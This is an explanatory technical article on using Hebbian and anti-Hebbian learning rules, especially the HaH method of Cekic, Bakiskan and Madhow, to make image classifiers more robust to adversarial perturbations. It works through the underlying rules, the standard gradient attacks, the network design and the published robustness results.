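# Hebbian and Anti-Hebbian Learning Rules as a Defence Against Adversarial Perturbations in Deep Neural Networks

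## What are Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rules, and what must they defend against?

Hebbian learning adjusts a neural network so that a neuron responds more strongly to the inputs that already activate it. Anti-Hebbian learning weakens that response. Both ideas began in theories of how brains learn, and machine-learning researchers later adopted them for artificial networks. A few groups have used them to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly to cause a mistake. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, reported that a network with Hebbian and anti-Hebbian terms in its training withstood such images better than an ordinary network, even though it was trained without adversarial examples.

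### Hebb's idea and Oja's correction

An artificial neuron multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the products. Its response is y = w · x, where w is the list of weights, which learning changes. In the first layer of an image classifier, x is a patch of pixel values and w works as a template, because among patches of equal overall strength, the neuron responds most strongly to the one proportional to w.

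In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one brain cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them becomes more effective. Hebb never wrote this down as a formula. Gerstner, in *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity*, draws two requirements from Hebb's wording. The rule must be local, meaning that the change in a connection depends only on information available at that connection, and both cells must be active together. The simplest formula that meets both requirements is

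Δw = η y x

where Δw is the change in the weights and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Each weight grows in proportion to its own input multiplied by the neuron's response.

Used alone, this rule makes the weight vector w grow without bound. An input that excites the neuron lengthens w, which makes the next response larger, and the larger response produces a larger step. Lecture slides from MIT include a short proof that, in the continuous version of the rule, the squared length of w changes at the rate 2ηy², which is never negative. Setting an upper limit on each weight does not solve the problem because, as Gerstner points out, if connections can only strengthen, all of them end up at the limit.

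The usual repair comes from Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*. It starts from a blunt remedy: take the Hebbian step, then divide w by its own length, so that the length returns to 1. When η is small, the length after the step is about 1 + ηy², and dividing by that is nearly the same as subtracting ηy²w. The two operations merge into one:

Δw = η y (x − y w)

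The first term inside the bracket is Hebb's. The second is a decay that strengthens with the response and holds the length of w close to 1. The merged rule also stays local, whereas explicitly dividing by the length requires each connection to have information about all the others. Because the length is nearly fixed, some weights can grow only if others shrink.

Oja also showed that, over many inputs, w settles towards the first principal component of the data, which (for data centred on zero) is the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the inputs consist of one fixed pattern plus random noise that is equally strong in every direction, the principal component is the pattern itself, and the neuron becomes a matched filter, a detector whose weights copy the signal.

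### One update, worked through

Suppose a neuron has input x = (0.6, 0.8), weights w = (1, 0) and η = 0.1. Both vectors have length 1, and the response is y = 0.6. The bracket in Oja's rule is x − 0.6w = (0, 0.8), which is the part of the input at right angles to the weights. Multiplying it by ηy = 0.06 gives a change of (0, 0.048), which a Hebbian update adds to the weights and an anti-Hebbian update subtracts.

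| Update | New weights | Length of w | Response to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Plain Hebb, no correction | (1.036, 0.048) | 1.037 | 0.660 |
| Hebbian, Oja's rule | (1, 0.048) | 1.001 | 0.638 |
| Anti-Hebbian, Oja's rule with the sign reversed | (1, −0.048) | 1.001 | 0.562 |

The plain rule produces the largest response, but more than a third of its gain comes from making w longer, which strengthens the neuron's response to everything, including noise. Under Oja's rule, nearly all of the gain comes from w turning almost three degrees towards x. Presenting the same input repeatedly keeps turning w until it equals x, where y = 1, the bracketed term is zero and learning stops. Repeated anti-Hebbian updates turn w away from x until the two are at right angles and the neuron no longer responds to that input.

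The decay term in Oja's rule pulls the length of w back towards 1, but reversing the rule's sign makes this term push the length away from 1. Krotov and Hopfield (2018) encountered this problem in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, with a local rule that uses both signs and reduces to Oja's in a special case. Their proof that the weights settle at a fixed length covers only the Hebbian part, but they found that in practice the weights still settle if the anti-Hebbian part is weak. Cekic and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the length of w whenever the network computes a response.

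### Competition between neurons

Oja's rule describes how a single neuron learns. If every neuron in a layer followed it independently, they would all learn the same principal component, and the layer would be no better than one neuron at telling images apart. The neurons have to compete so that they learn different patterns.

Neurons in the cerebral cortex compete by inhibiting their neighbours, which is called lateral inhibition. Artificial versions are called winner-take-all (WTA). *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a hard form, in which only the winning neuron stays active, from a soft form, in which the winner weakens the others without silencing them. Divisive normalisation has a similar effect. It divides each neuron's activation by a measure of the activity around it, so strong responses shrink weak ones.

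Competition can also determine the sign of each neuron's update. In the fast version of the Krotov–Hopfield rule, the neuron that responds most to an image receives a Hebbian update, and a lower-ranked neuron, typically the runner-up, receives a smaller anti-Hebbian one. This moves the first neuron's template towards the image and the other's away from it, so the two templates become less similar. The sign change has a precedent in the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule of 1982, under which an active input's connection strengthens if the receiving neuron fires above a threshold rate and weakens if it fires below it. In that earlier rule, patterns compete for the response of a single neuron, whereas in the Krotov–Hopfield rule, neurons compete to respond to each pattern.

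### The older sense of "anti-Hebbian"

Neuroscientists may know the term "anti-Hebbian" from a different mechanism. In 1990 Peter Földiák described a layer of neurons that inhibit one another through connections that learn. As Seung (2018) explains in *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network*, these connections are called anti-Hebbian because the inhibitory connection between two neurons gets stronger when both are active together, which makes its negative weight more negative. The weights from the input to the neurons remain Hebbian.

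This inhibition is meant to decorrelate the neurons. In the variant that Seung builds on, the inhibition between two neurons strengthens when the product of their activities exceeds a set target and weakens when the product is below it. Neurons that often fire together therefore suppress each other until they no longer do, which lets each learn a different feature. Seung's own network uses a small population of separate inhibitory neurons to provide the inhibition. It had 64 excitatory neurons and five inhibitory ones, and was trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. During training, it went from having every excitatory neuron active to having few active at a time, and many of the learned templates looked like pen strokes. With a single inhibitory neuron, a long tail of highly correlated pairs remained.

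Földiák's mechanism changes the connections between neurons in the same layer, whereas the anti-Hebbian updates of Cekic and colleagues and of Krotov and Hopfield change a neuron's input weights, and so its template. Both mechanisms push neurons towards different features, which is probably why the shared name has survived. The distinction matters for robustness because evidence about decorrelating lateral connections does not apply to turning templates away from inputs. In the work on adversarial robustness discussed here, an anti-Hebbian update is always a change to the input weights.

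### What an attacker is allowed to do

Let x now stand for a whole image that a classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier mislabels. The attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that researchers proposing defences generally test them against untargeted attacks, since a model that resists these also resists targeted ones.

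A norm-bounded adversarial example x′ is close to the original input x in the sense that a norm of the difference x′ − x does not exceed a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ0, which counts how many values changed, are less common.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image divides that range into 255 steps. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to two steps, too little for a viewer to notice. Cekic and colleagues report results at this budget and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in each photograph, an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 moves each by little more than one step, but an attacker who concentrates it on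 a single value can move that value by about 64 steps. Because the two budgets permit different attacks, a defence can do well under one norm and badly under another.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the large effect of these small changes to the weighted sum that every neuron computes. An attacker who can move each of n inputs by ε increases this sum the most by giving each change the same sign as the corresponding weight. The total increase is then εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of inputs even if each change stays the same size.

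Keeping the weight vector at length 1, as Oja's rule does, slows this growth but doesn't stop it. For a neuron with 3,072 equal weights and a total length of 1, an attacker who changes each input by up to 2/255 can shift the response by about 0.43. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the response by only 0.008. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of inputs, so a network that tolerates random noise can still fail under attack.

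### How attacks work

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and any other details of the defence. A black-box attacker knows less, and may only be able to submit images and read the network's answers, or to prepare adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they transfer to the target. Researchers normally claim white-box robustness for their defences, which is the more demanding standard. The difference in accuracy between the two settings can be large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the paper's strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks.

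Most white-box attacks turn the machinery of training around. Training computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels and changes the pixels to raise it. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step:

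x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every pixel value moves by the full budget. One step is often enough to cause a misclassification. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the resulting images, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%.

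Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL))

The step size is α, and Π projects the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Attackers usually begin at a random point within the budget and often restart several times. Taking several steps finds adversarial examples that a single step misses, because the gradient changes along the way. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

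PGD's reputation rests on an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better adversarial examples. That inference is reasonable for the networks they studied, which were conventional ones with and without adversarial training. It is less clearly reasonable for networks with winner-take-all layers or hard thresholds, where the loss can jump as the image changes.

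AutoAttack is meant to make testing more uniform. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that only queries the model, and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Researchers don't need to tune step sizes by hand, so they cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

The usual score in these tests is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is best read as an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on images where the tested attack failed.

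### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The established defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples generated as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for any change within the budget and y for the correct label. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part trains the network against it. The method works at least in part. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples of handwritten digits, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes tend to cancel out.

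With PGD, however, every step of adversarial training requires a multi-step attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only have to classify clean images. In addition, the designer must choose the permitted changes in advance. A Hebbian rule that produced robust features as a by-product would avoid both the repeated attacks and this choice, which is the main practical attraction of the approach.

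But a defence can also score well because of gradient masking, where the gradients don't help the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. Its output is constant under tiny changes to almost any image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM and PGD can't use it to find an attack. Yet a small change can still flip a pixel near the rounding threshold, which may change the classification.

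Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen published defences and circumvented every one with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. Nearly all the original papers had already included some adaptive testing. One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point gives little information about neighbouring points, as the designers intended. Hebbian networks also commonly use competition and thresholding, so a good PGD score is weaker evidence of robustness for them than for a conventional network.

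### Two ways of using the rules

Researchers have brought Hebbian rules into classifiers in two ways. One keeps backpropagation, the standard training procedure, which uses the error at the output to calculate how each weight in the network should change. The designer adds a training objective at selected layers that favours Hebbian changes in strongly active neurons and anti-Hebbian changes in the others. Training then balances this objective against reducing the classification error. The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) method of Cekic and colleagues works this way.

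The alternative is to train the features with a local rule alone, using no labels and no error signal from later layers. Krotov and Hopfield's rule and SoftHebb, the soft winner-take-all method of Moraitis and colleagues, both work this way. Labels are typically used only at the end, when a conventional classifier is trained on the finished features. Krotov and Hopfield, for example, freeze the weights of the Hebbian layer and train the layer above it by gradient descent.

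A white-box attacker can use backpropagation even against a network trained without it, because the attacker differentiates the finished network. Moraitis and colleagues therefore tested SoftHebb with PGD.

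## How does the HaH method put Hebbian and anti-Hebbian updates into a deep network?

The HaH method changes the early layers of an ordinary image classifier. In a standard network, a large fraction of the activations in each layer are small. Cekic and colleagues wanted a small fraction of strong activations instead. To get this, they used the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian training objective and added operations within the layers to make strong responses suppress weak ones. The objective is used only during training, but the operations stay in the finished network, so an attacker has to get past them.

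The classifier is VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network from 2014. A neuron in a convolutional layer, or filter, applies the same weights to every small patch of the image, giving one response per location. *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer* (Puranik, Beirami and colleagues, 2023), which introduced HaH's successor TEXP, gives the dimensions of the first layer for CIFAR-10 images. This layer has 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, and applies them at 32 × 32 = 1,024 locations. Each filter therefore has 27 weights, and the layer produces 65,536 responses per image.

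### Inside one HaH block

A standard block in this network consists of a convolution, a ReLU (which replaces negative responses with zero) and batch normalisation (which rescales each filter's responses using averages collected over many training images). A HaH block replaces the batch normalisation with divisive normalisation followed by a threshold.

The convolution and ReLU together compute

y = max(0, w · x / ‖w‖)

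where x is the patch, w is the filter's weight vector and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Dividing by the length makes the response equal to ‖x‖ cos θ whenever it is positive, with θ the angle between the weights and the patch. Only the direction of w matters, so no filter can outrank another just by having larger weights. Because the division is part of computing the response, training needs no penalty on large weights and no rescaling after each step. Cekic and colleagues used the same normalisation in the unmodified blocks and in the ordinary VGG-16 that served as their baseline, where it slightly improved accuracy, so it cannot explain any difference between the two networks.

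Divisive normalisation comes next. It turns the response y of each filter at a location into

z = y / (σM_max + (1 − σ)M)

M is the mean response of all the filters at that location, and M_max is the largest value of M anywhere in the image. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to M_max. Cekic and colleagues set it to 0.1.

Suppose a layer has only four filters, M_max is 1, and the filters respond to one patch with 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.6, so the denominator is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the outputs are about 3.13, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.16. The first output is still ten times the second, because dividing every response at a location by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. The suppression becomes visible only when one filter's outputs at different locations are compared:

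| Location | Responses of the four filters | M | Denominator | Output of the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong response | 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.31 |
| Only weak responses | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.235 | 0.85 |
| Nearly blank patch | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.18 |

The second filter responds with 0.2 at the first two locations, but its output is much lower where another filter responds strongly. With σ at 0.1, M_max keeps the output low for the blank patch in the third row. If σ were 0, the second filter's output would be 1.33 in both the second and third rows, and faint noise would look as strong as a real pattern.

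The formula also makes the block insensitive to scale. Doubling every number in the block's input doubles y, M and M_max and leaves z unchanged. Batch normalisation lacks this property because its averages are fixed once training ends.

The last operation is the threshold. For each filter and each image, the block sets a value τ, keeps every z that is at least τ and replaces the others with zero. Cekic and colleagues chose τ so that each filter keeps the largest 20% of its outputs, which in the first layer means about 205 of the 1,024 locations. They also mention that setting τ to the filter's mean output on that image is simpler and works well, but keeps more activations.

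This threshold compares a filter's output at each location with the same filter's outputs across the image, not with the outputs of other filters at that location. Every filter therefore passes on some output for every image, even one it fits poorly. The threshold also sets outputs just below τ to zero but leaves those just above it unchanged, so a tiny change in the pixels can switch an activation on or off, as in the k-winners-take-all defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

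### The cost and the total loss

During training, each HaH block also contributes a cost that depends on its own responses. At every location, the method sorts the N filters by response and computes

(mean of the top K responses) − λ × (mean of the other N − K responses)

The number K sets how many filters count as winners, and λ sets the weight given to the others. The formula uses y, the response before divisive normalisation, and requires no labels. Averaging its value over all locations and images gives L_block, which training is meant to increase. For the four responses above, with K = 1 and λ = 0.1, the value at that location is 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.133, or about 1.99.

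The total loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = L_disc − Σ α L_block

L_disc is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. The sum runs over the HaH blocks, and each block has its own weight α. Cekic and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Influence of M_max in divisive normalisation | 0.1 |
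| τ | Share of each filter's outputs that pass the threshold | 20% |
| K | Share of filters that count as winners at each location | 10% |
| λ | Weight of the anti-Hebbian term | 0.1 |
| α | Weight of the cost in blocks 1 to 6 | 0.0045, 0.0025, 0.0013, 0.001, 0.0008, 0.0005 |
| Training | Adam optimiser, 100 passes through the data | Learning rate 0.001, cut tenfold after 60 and again after 80 |

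K limits the selection to 10% of the filters at each location, while the threshold keeps 20% of the locations for each filter.

The weight α falls ninefold from the first block to the sixth, so the HaH term shapes the earliest features most. Its influence depends on the relative size of the gradients as well as on α, which is at most 0.0045. The gradient of the classification loss shrinks as the network learns to fit its training images, and nothing makes the HaH gradient shrink in the same way. The HaH term's share of each weight change therefore probably grows during training.

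### Why the cost turns the weights

The cost is a statement about responses, and its connection to Hebbian learning appears only in its gradient. For a filter with a positive response, y = w · x / ‖w‖. Changing w affects both the product on top and the length underneath, and the quotient rule gives

∂y/∂w = x/‖w‖ − (w · x) w/‖w‖³ = (1/‖w‖) (x − y w/‖w‖)

The last bracket is the patch x minus its projection onto the weight vector w, which leaves the part of x perpendicular to w. When w has length 1, the bracket becomes x − yw, as in Oja's rule.

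*Towards robust, interpretable neural networks via Hebbian/anti-Hebbian learning* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022) derives this gradient and explains it geometrically. The Hebbian update raises the mean of the top K responses by moving each winner's weights along the gradient. If the step is small enough not to overshoot, w turns towards x, θ shrinks and the response ‖x‖ cos θ grows. The anti-Hebbian update comes from the term with λ, which has the opposite sign, so the other filters move against the gradient, turn away from x and respond less.

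The gradient also explains why anti-Hebbian updates do not destabilise the weights, as reversing the sign of Oja's rule can. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles to w makes w slightly longer, whether it points towards the patch or away from it. *Weight Normalization* (2016) shows that the length therefore grows with every update under plain gradient descent. This growth is harmless in a HaH block because the length cancels out of the response, but it slows learning. If w doubles in length, the gradient halves and a step of any given size turns w half as far, so each update turns w only a quarter as far. This holds only roughly for HaH, because the Adam optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately, so the step is no longer exactly at right angles to w.

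### A strong pull and a weak push

The Hebbian updates are much stronger than the anti-Hebbian ones. In the first layer, 10% of the 64 filters is 6.4, rounded here to K = 6, so six filters win at each location and 58 do not. Differentiating the cost multiplies each winner's gradient by 1/6, or about 0.167, and each other filter's gradient by 0.1/58, or about 0.0017. The Hebbian multiplier is therefore about 97 times larger. A factor of 10 comes from λ = 0.1, and the remaining factor of 9.7 comes from spreading the anti-Hebbian term over 58 filters instead of six.

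Some losing filters do not receive even this small update. When w · x is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and a slight change in the weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero. Anti-Hebbian updates can therefore turn a filter away from a patch only until the filter stops responding to it.

The following example applies three of the 64 filters, simplified to two weights each, to the patch x = (0.6, 0.8). The last column gives the size of the change due to the cost function, before α and the learning rate scale it down.

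| Filter | Weights | Response | Length of x at right angles to w | Multiplier | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top six | (1, 0) | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1/6 | 0.133 towards x |
| Active, outside the top six | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.352 | 0.936 | 0.1/58 | 0.0016 away from x |
| Silent | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.800 | 0.1/58 | 0, because of the ReLU |

Here the winning filter changes about 83 times as much as the active losing filter, not 97 times, because the gradient is larger for a filter that points further from the patch.

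The published descriptions differ on whether the silent filter is updated. Cekic and colleagues define y with the ReLU in their main paper, which gives the zero in the last row. The article accompanying their software leaves the ReLU out of the formula and applies the cost function to the convolution outputs. Taken literally, that version would also update the silent filter, turning it until it pointed in the opposite direction to the patch.

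Each filter meets 1,024 patches in every image, wins at some and loses at others, and training adds up the pulls and pushes. If every filter won equally often, it would win at about 9% of locations, and its pulls would have ten times the combined weight of its pushes. This imbalance is much smaller than the one at a single location but still large, so at these settings HaH is mainly a Hebbian method with a light anti-Hebbian correction. The ranking probably does more than the push to keep the filters different from one another, because it reserves the strong pull for the few filters that already fit a patch best.

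A filter that never ranked in the top six would receive only anti-Hebbian updates from the cost. It would still learn from the classification loss, because the threshold lets a fifth of its outputs through on every image.

### Confining the cost to its own layer

Backpropagation would normally carry the gradient of a cost in the fourth block back through the third, second and first. Bakiskan (2022) reports in the dissertation *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning* that, when this was allowed, the earlier layers adjusted their weights so that the same few filters in later layers were highly active for almost every image. Those filters satisfied the Hebbian cost but carried little information about the image, and the network used the remaining filters to classify.

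The remedy was to stop each block's HaH gradient at that block. That gradient can then change the block's own weights but not the weights that produce its input, so it can raise the winners' responses only by making the block's weights match the input better. Dividing by the length of w also prevents a layer from raising its responses by enlarging its weights.

The classification loss still backpropagates through the whole network, so the first block's weights change in response to both the classification error and that block's own HaH cost, but not to later blocks' HaH costs. The procedure is therefore not strictly gradient descent on the total loss, which would include the effect of early weights on later HaH costs.

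### In what sense is this Hebbian?

Taken alone, the HaH part of a weight change is local. It uses the patch, the filter's own weights and the ranking of responses within the layer, with no error signal from the output. It is less strictly local than Hebb's rule, because the direction of a filter's update depends on how all the other filters in the layer responded.

HaH uses that ranking where Hebb's rule uses the strength of the neuron's response. Under the plain rule and Oja's, the response y multiplies the update, so a neuron that responds twice as strongly learns faster from the same input, other things being equal. In HaH, the response determines only whether a filter is among the top K. It doesn't multiply the update, whose size depends on the length of the patch and the angle between the patch and the weights.

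The difference can reverse which filter learns more, because HaH updates a winning filter more the worse it matches the patch. Suppose two winning filters have weights of length 1 and respond to a patch of length 1 with 0.9 and 0.3. Oja's rule changes their weights in proportion to 0.39 and 0.29, so the filter with the stronger response moves more. HaH changes them in proportion to 0.44 and 0.95, so the filter with the weaker response moves more than twice as far as the other.

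Krotov and Hopfield's fast rule also chooses the sign of an update by rank, but it updates only two neurons per input, whereas HaH updates all the active filters. The larger difference is that in a HaH network the classification loss acts on the same weights. Each filter's change is a compromise between this loss and the HaH cost, so a winning filter can turn away from the patch if the gradient of the classification loss is strong enough in that direction. HaH is therefore better understood as supervised learning with a Hebbian bias than as Hebbian learning that models the brain.

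### Why VGG-16, and why six blocks?

Cekic and colleagues chose VGG-16 because its layers form a single chain. The more modern ResNet has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, letting information bypass the layers in between. This complicates the idea of building features from the bottom up, where each layer learns patterns in the previous layer's output. Cekic (2022), in *Robust Learning Techniques for Deep Neural Networks*, suggests studying architectures with such connections in future work.

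HaH modifies the early blocks because of the same bottom-up reasoning. Bakiskan's dissertation offers some independent support, from experiments on adversarial training rather than on HaH. In one, Bakiskan trained a network normally, froze its early layers, reset the later ones and trained those on adversarial examples. When the frozen part extended beyond a certain depth, the later layers failed to learn and the network did no better than random guessing. This suggests that training the later layers could not make the network robust if its early features were fragile.

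In *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) report that six was the largest number of HaH blocks they managed to train in VGG-16. Bakiskan attributes the failure of versions with more blocks to inputs that become too small for divisive normalisation to work with. The other seven of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers learn from the classification loss alone. Puranik and colleagues later changed only the first layer.

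### The released software

Cekic and colleagues released the method as an add-on for PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks. Cekic and Bakiskan's package page, *Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Learning for Pytorch*, lists it as hahtorch, version 0.0.5. The loss term, the divisive normalisation and the threshold are separate components, so a researcher can use one without the others. Another tool records the inputs and outputs of chosen layers during training, letting researchers check whether activations are becoming fewer and stronger.

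Cekic and colleagues designed the block in their software to replace standard blocks in VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, and the cost function can be applied to any set of numbers in a network, including the weights. However, the results they published with the software come from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

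## How much robustness did HaH add, and which parts produced it?

In the main experiment, the six-block HaH network was roughly twice as accurate under attack as an ordinary VGG-16, but it still misclassified more than 70% of the attacked images. Cekic and colleagues trained both networks for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Neither network saw noisy or adversarial images during training, so the difference in robustness comes from the modified blocks and the training loss added for them.

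| Test images | Ordinary VGG-16 | HaH | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5% | 87.3% | −5.2 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 26.6% | 64.0% | +37.4 |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 2/255 | 10.4% | 21.5% | +11.1 |
| ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | 13.9% | 27.6% | +13.7 |

The attack in the last two rows is AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ attack made the ordinary network misclassify about 89% of the images it had classified correctly when clean, compared with 75% for HaH. But HaH made about 70% more mistakes on clean images, with an error rate of 12.7% instead of 7.5%. Cekic and colleagues call this a slight decrease in accuracy, which understates the loss.

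HaH helped far more against random changes than against adversarial ones. The HaH network classified 64% of images correctly under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 27.6% under the ℓ2 attack, even though the noise changed the images much more. The noise typically moved a pixel value by about 25 of its 255 steps, and its ℓ2 length was about 5.5, or 22 times the attacker's budget.

Another test used the fast minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change to each image that flips the network's answer. HaH required a larger change on average in all four norms (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). Cekic and colleagues reported these averages only in a bar chart, which shows HaH's ℓ∞ average below 0.006, or about 1.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its ℓ0 average is below ten of the 3,072 values in an image. HaH therefore makes attacks harder, but a change too small to see can still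 flip the answer on a typical image.

### Sparsity and noise inside the network

Cekic and colleagues checked whether HaH produced the few strong activations they wanted. At each location, they divided the ℓ1 norm of the filters' activations by the ℓ2 norm. This ratio is 1 when a single filter responds and rises to the square root of the number of filters when all respond equally. For the four filters in the earlier example of divisive normalisation, the ratio is 1.19 at the location with one strong response and 1.90 at the location with only weak ones. After rescaling, the ratio was lower for HaH than for ordinary VGG-16 throughout the first six blocks, so HaH's activations were sparser.

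The threshold may account for some of that difference. It sets 80% of each filter's outputs to zero, so a measurement taken after it would show sparse activations whatever the filters had learned. The papers do not specify where in the block the measurement was taken. Batch normalisation also affects the measurement because it shifts zeros to other values, so Puranik and colleagues measured the sparsity of ordinary VGG-16 before batch normalisation. Divisive normalisation does not directly affect the ratio.

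A more informative measurement borrows the signal-to-noise ratio from radio engineering. It compares what block n receives for a clean image x with what it receives when random noise r corrupts the image:

SNRₙ = 10 log₁₀ (average of ‖fₙ(x)‖² / ‖fₙ(x + r) − fₙ(x)‖²)

Here fₙ(x) is the input to block n, and the result is in decibels. At 0 dB, the change that noise makes to the block's input is as large in length as the input itself. Shrinking all the activations does not improve the score, because the numerator and denominator shrink together.

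The ratio was higher for HaH than for the ordinary network, especially in the first six blocks. This fits the large gain in accuracy on noisy images and suggests that the early blocks remove noise before it reaches the rest of the network. But Bakiskan measured the ratio with Gaussian noise, so the result gives little information about changes that an attacker chooses.

### The five-run repeat

The 2022 papers give one figure for each test and don't estimate how much it would vary with different random initial weights. Puranik and colleagues later supplied that estimate by training HaH five times, with the original code and settings, as a baseline for TEXP. The figures after ± are standard errors.

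| Test images | Ordinary VGG-16, five runs | HaH, 2022 | HaH, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.26 ± 0.04% | 87.3% | 87.72 ± 0.15% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 24.80 ± 1.24% | 64.0% | 62.76 ± 0.40% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 2/255 | 10.30 ± 0.21% | 21.5% | 20.04 ± 0.38% |
| ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | 13.34 ± 0.14% | 27.6% | 26.30 ± 0.52% |
| ℓ1 attack, budget 3 | 10.14 ± 0.22% | not given | 29.98 ± 0.45% |

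The original accuracies under attack are slightly higher than the new averages. The standard deviation of single runs, calculated by multiplying the standard error by the square root of five, is about 0.85 points for the ℓ∞ attack and 1.2 for the ℓ2 attack. Both original figures lie within two standard deviations of the new averages, so the 2022 network was probably slightly better than a typical run but not an outlier. The ℓ1 result is also useful because Cekic and colleagues reported gains in all four norms but printed AutoAttack accuracies for only two.

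This repeat comes from the same research group, as Upamanyu Madhow, who supervised the HaH work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is an author of both papers. The group had no obvious reason to flatter HaH in 2024, when it was trying to outperform that method, but reusing the HaH code would have carried over any mistake in it. The journal that published the HaH software reports that Code Ocean, a service for running research code, certified the code as reproducible. That certificate has the same limit because it concerns the designers' own code. A replication by another group with independently written code would be a stronger check, but none has come to light.

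Puranik and colleagues found that training took nearly six times as long with HaH. One pass through the data took 107.3 seconds with HaH and 18.9 seconds without it on an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, and 34.6 and 5.9 seconds on the faster A100. Much of the extra time probably goes into sorting activations, which HaH does to set its thresholds and to rank filters for the training objective. Classifying images with the trained network took 25% longer on the A100 and 43% longer on the 1080 Ti.

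This weakens one argument for HaH, that it avoids the extra computation of generating attacks during training. Adversarial training with five PGD steps runs the network forwards and backwards about six times for each batch of images, while ordinary training does so once. By that rough count, HaH as released takes about as long to train. Faster code could shorten this, since the method doesn't need to search for adversarial examples.

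### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of HaH matter, Cekic and colleagues ran an ablation, removing the training cost, the divisive normalisation and the threshold one at a time while keeping the other two.

| Network | Clean | Noise | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Full HaH | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Without the HaH cost | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
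| Batch normalisation in place of divisive | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| Without the threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

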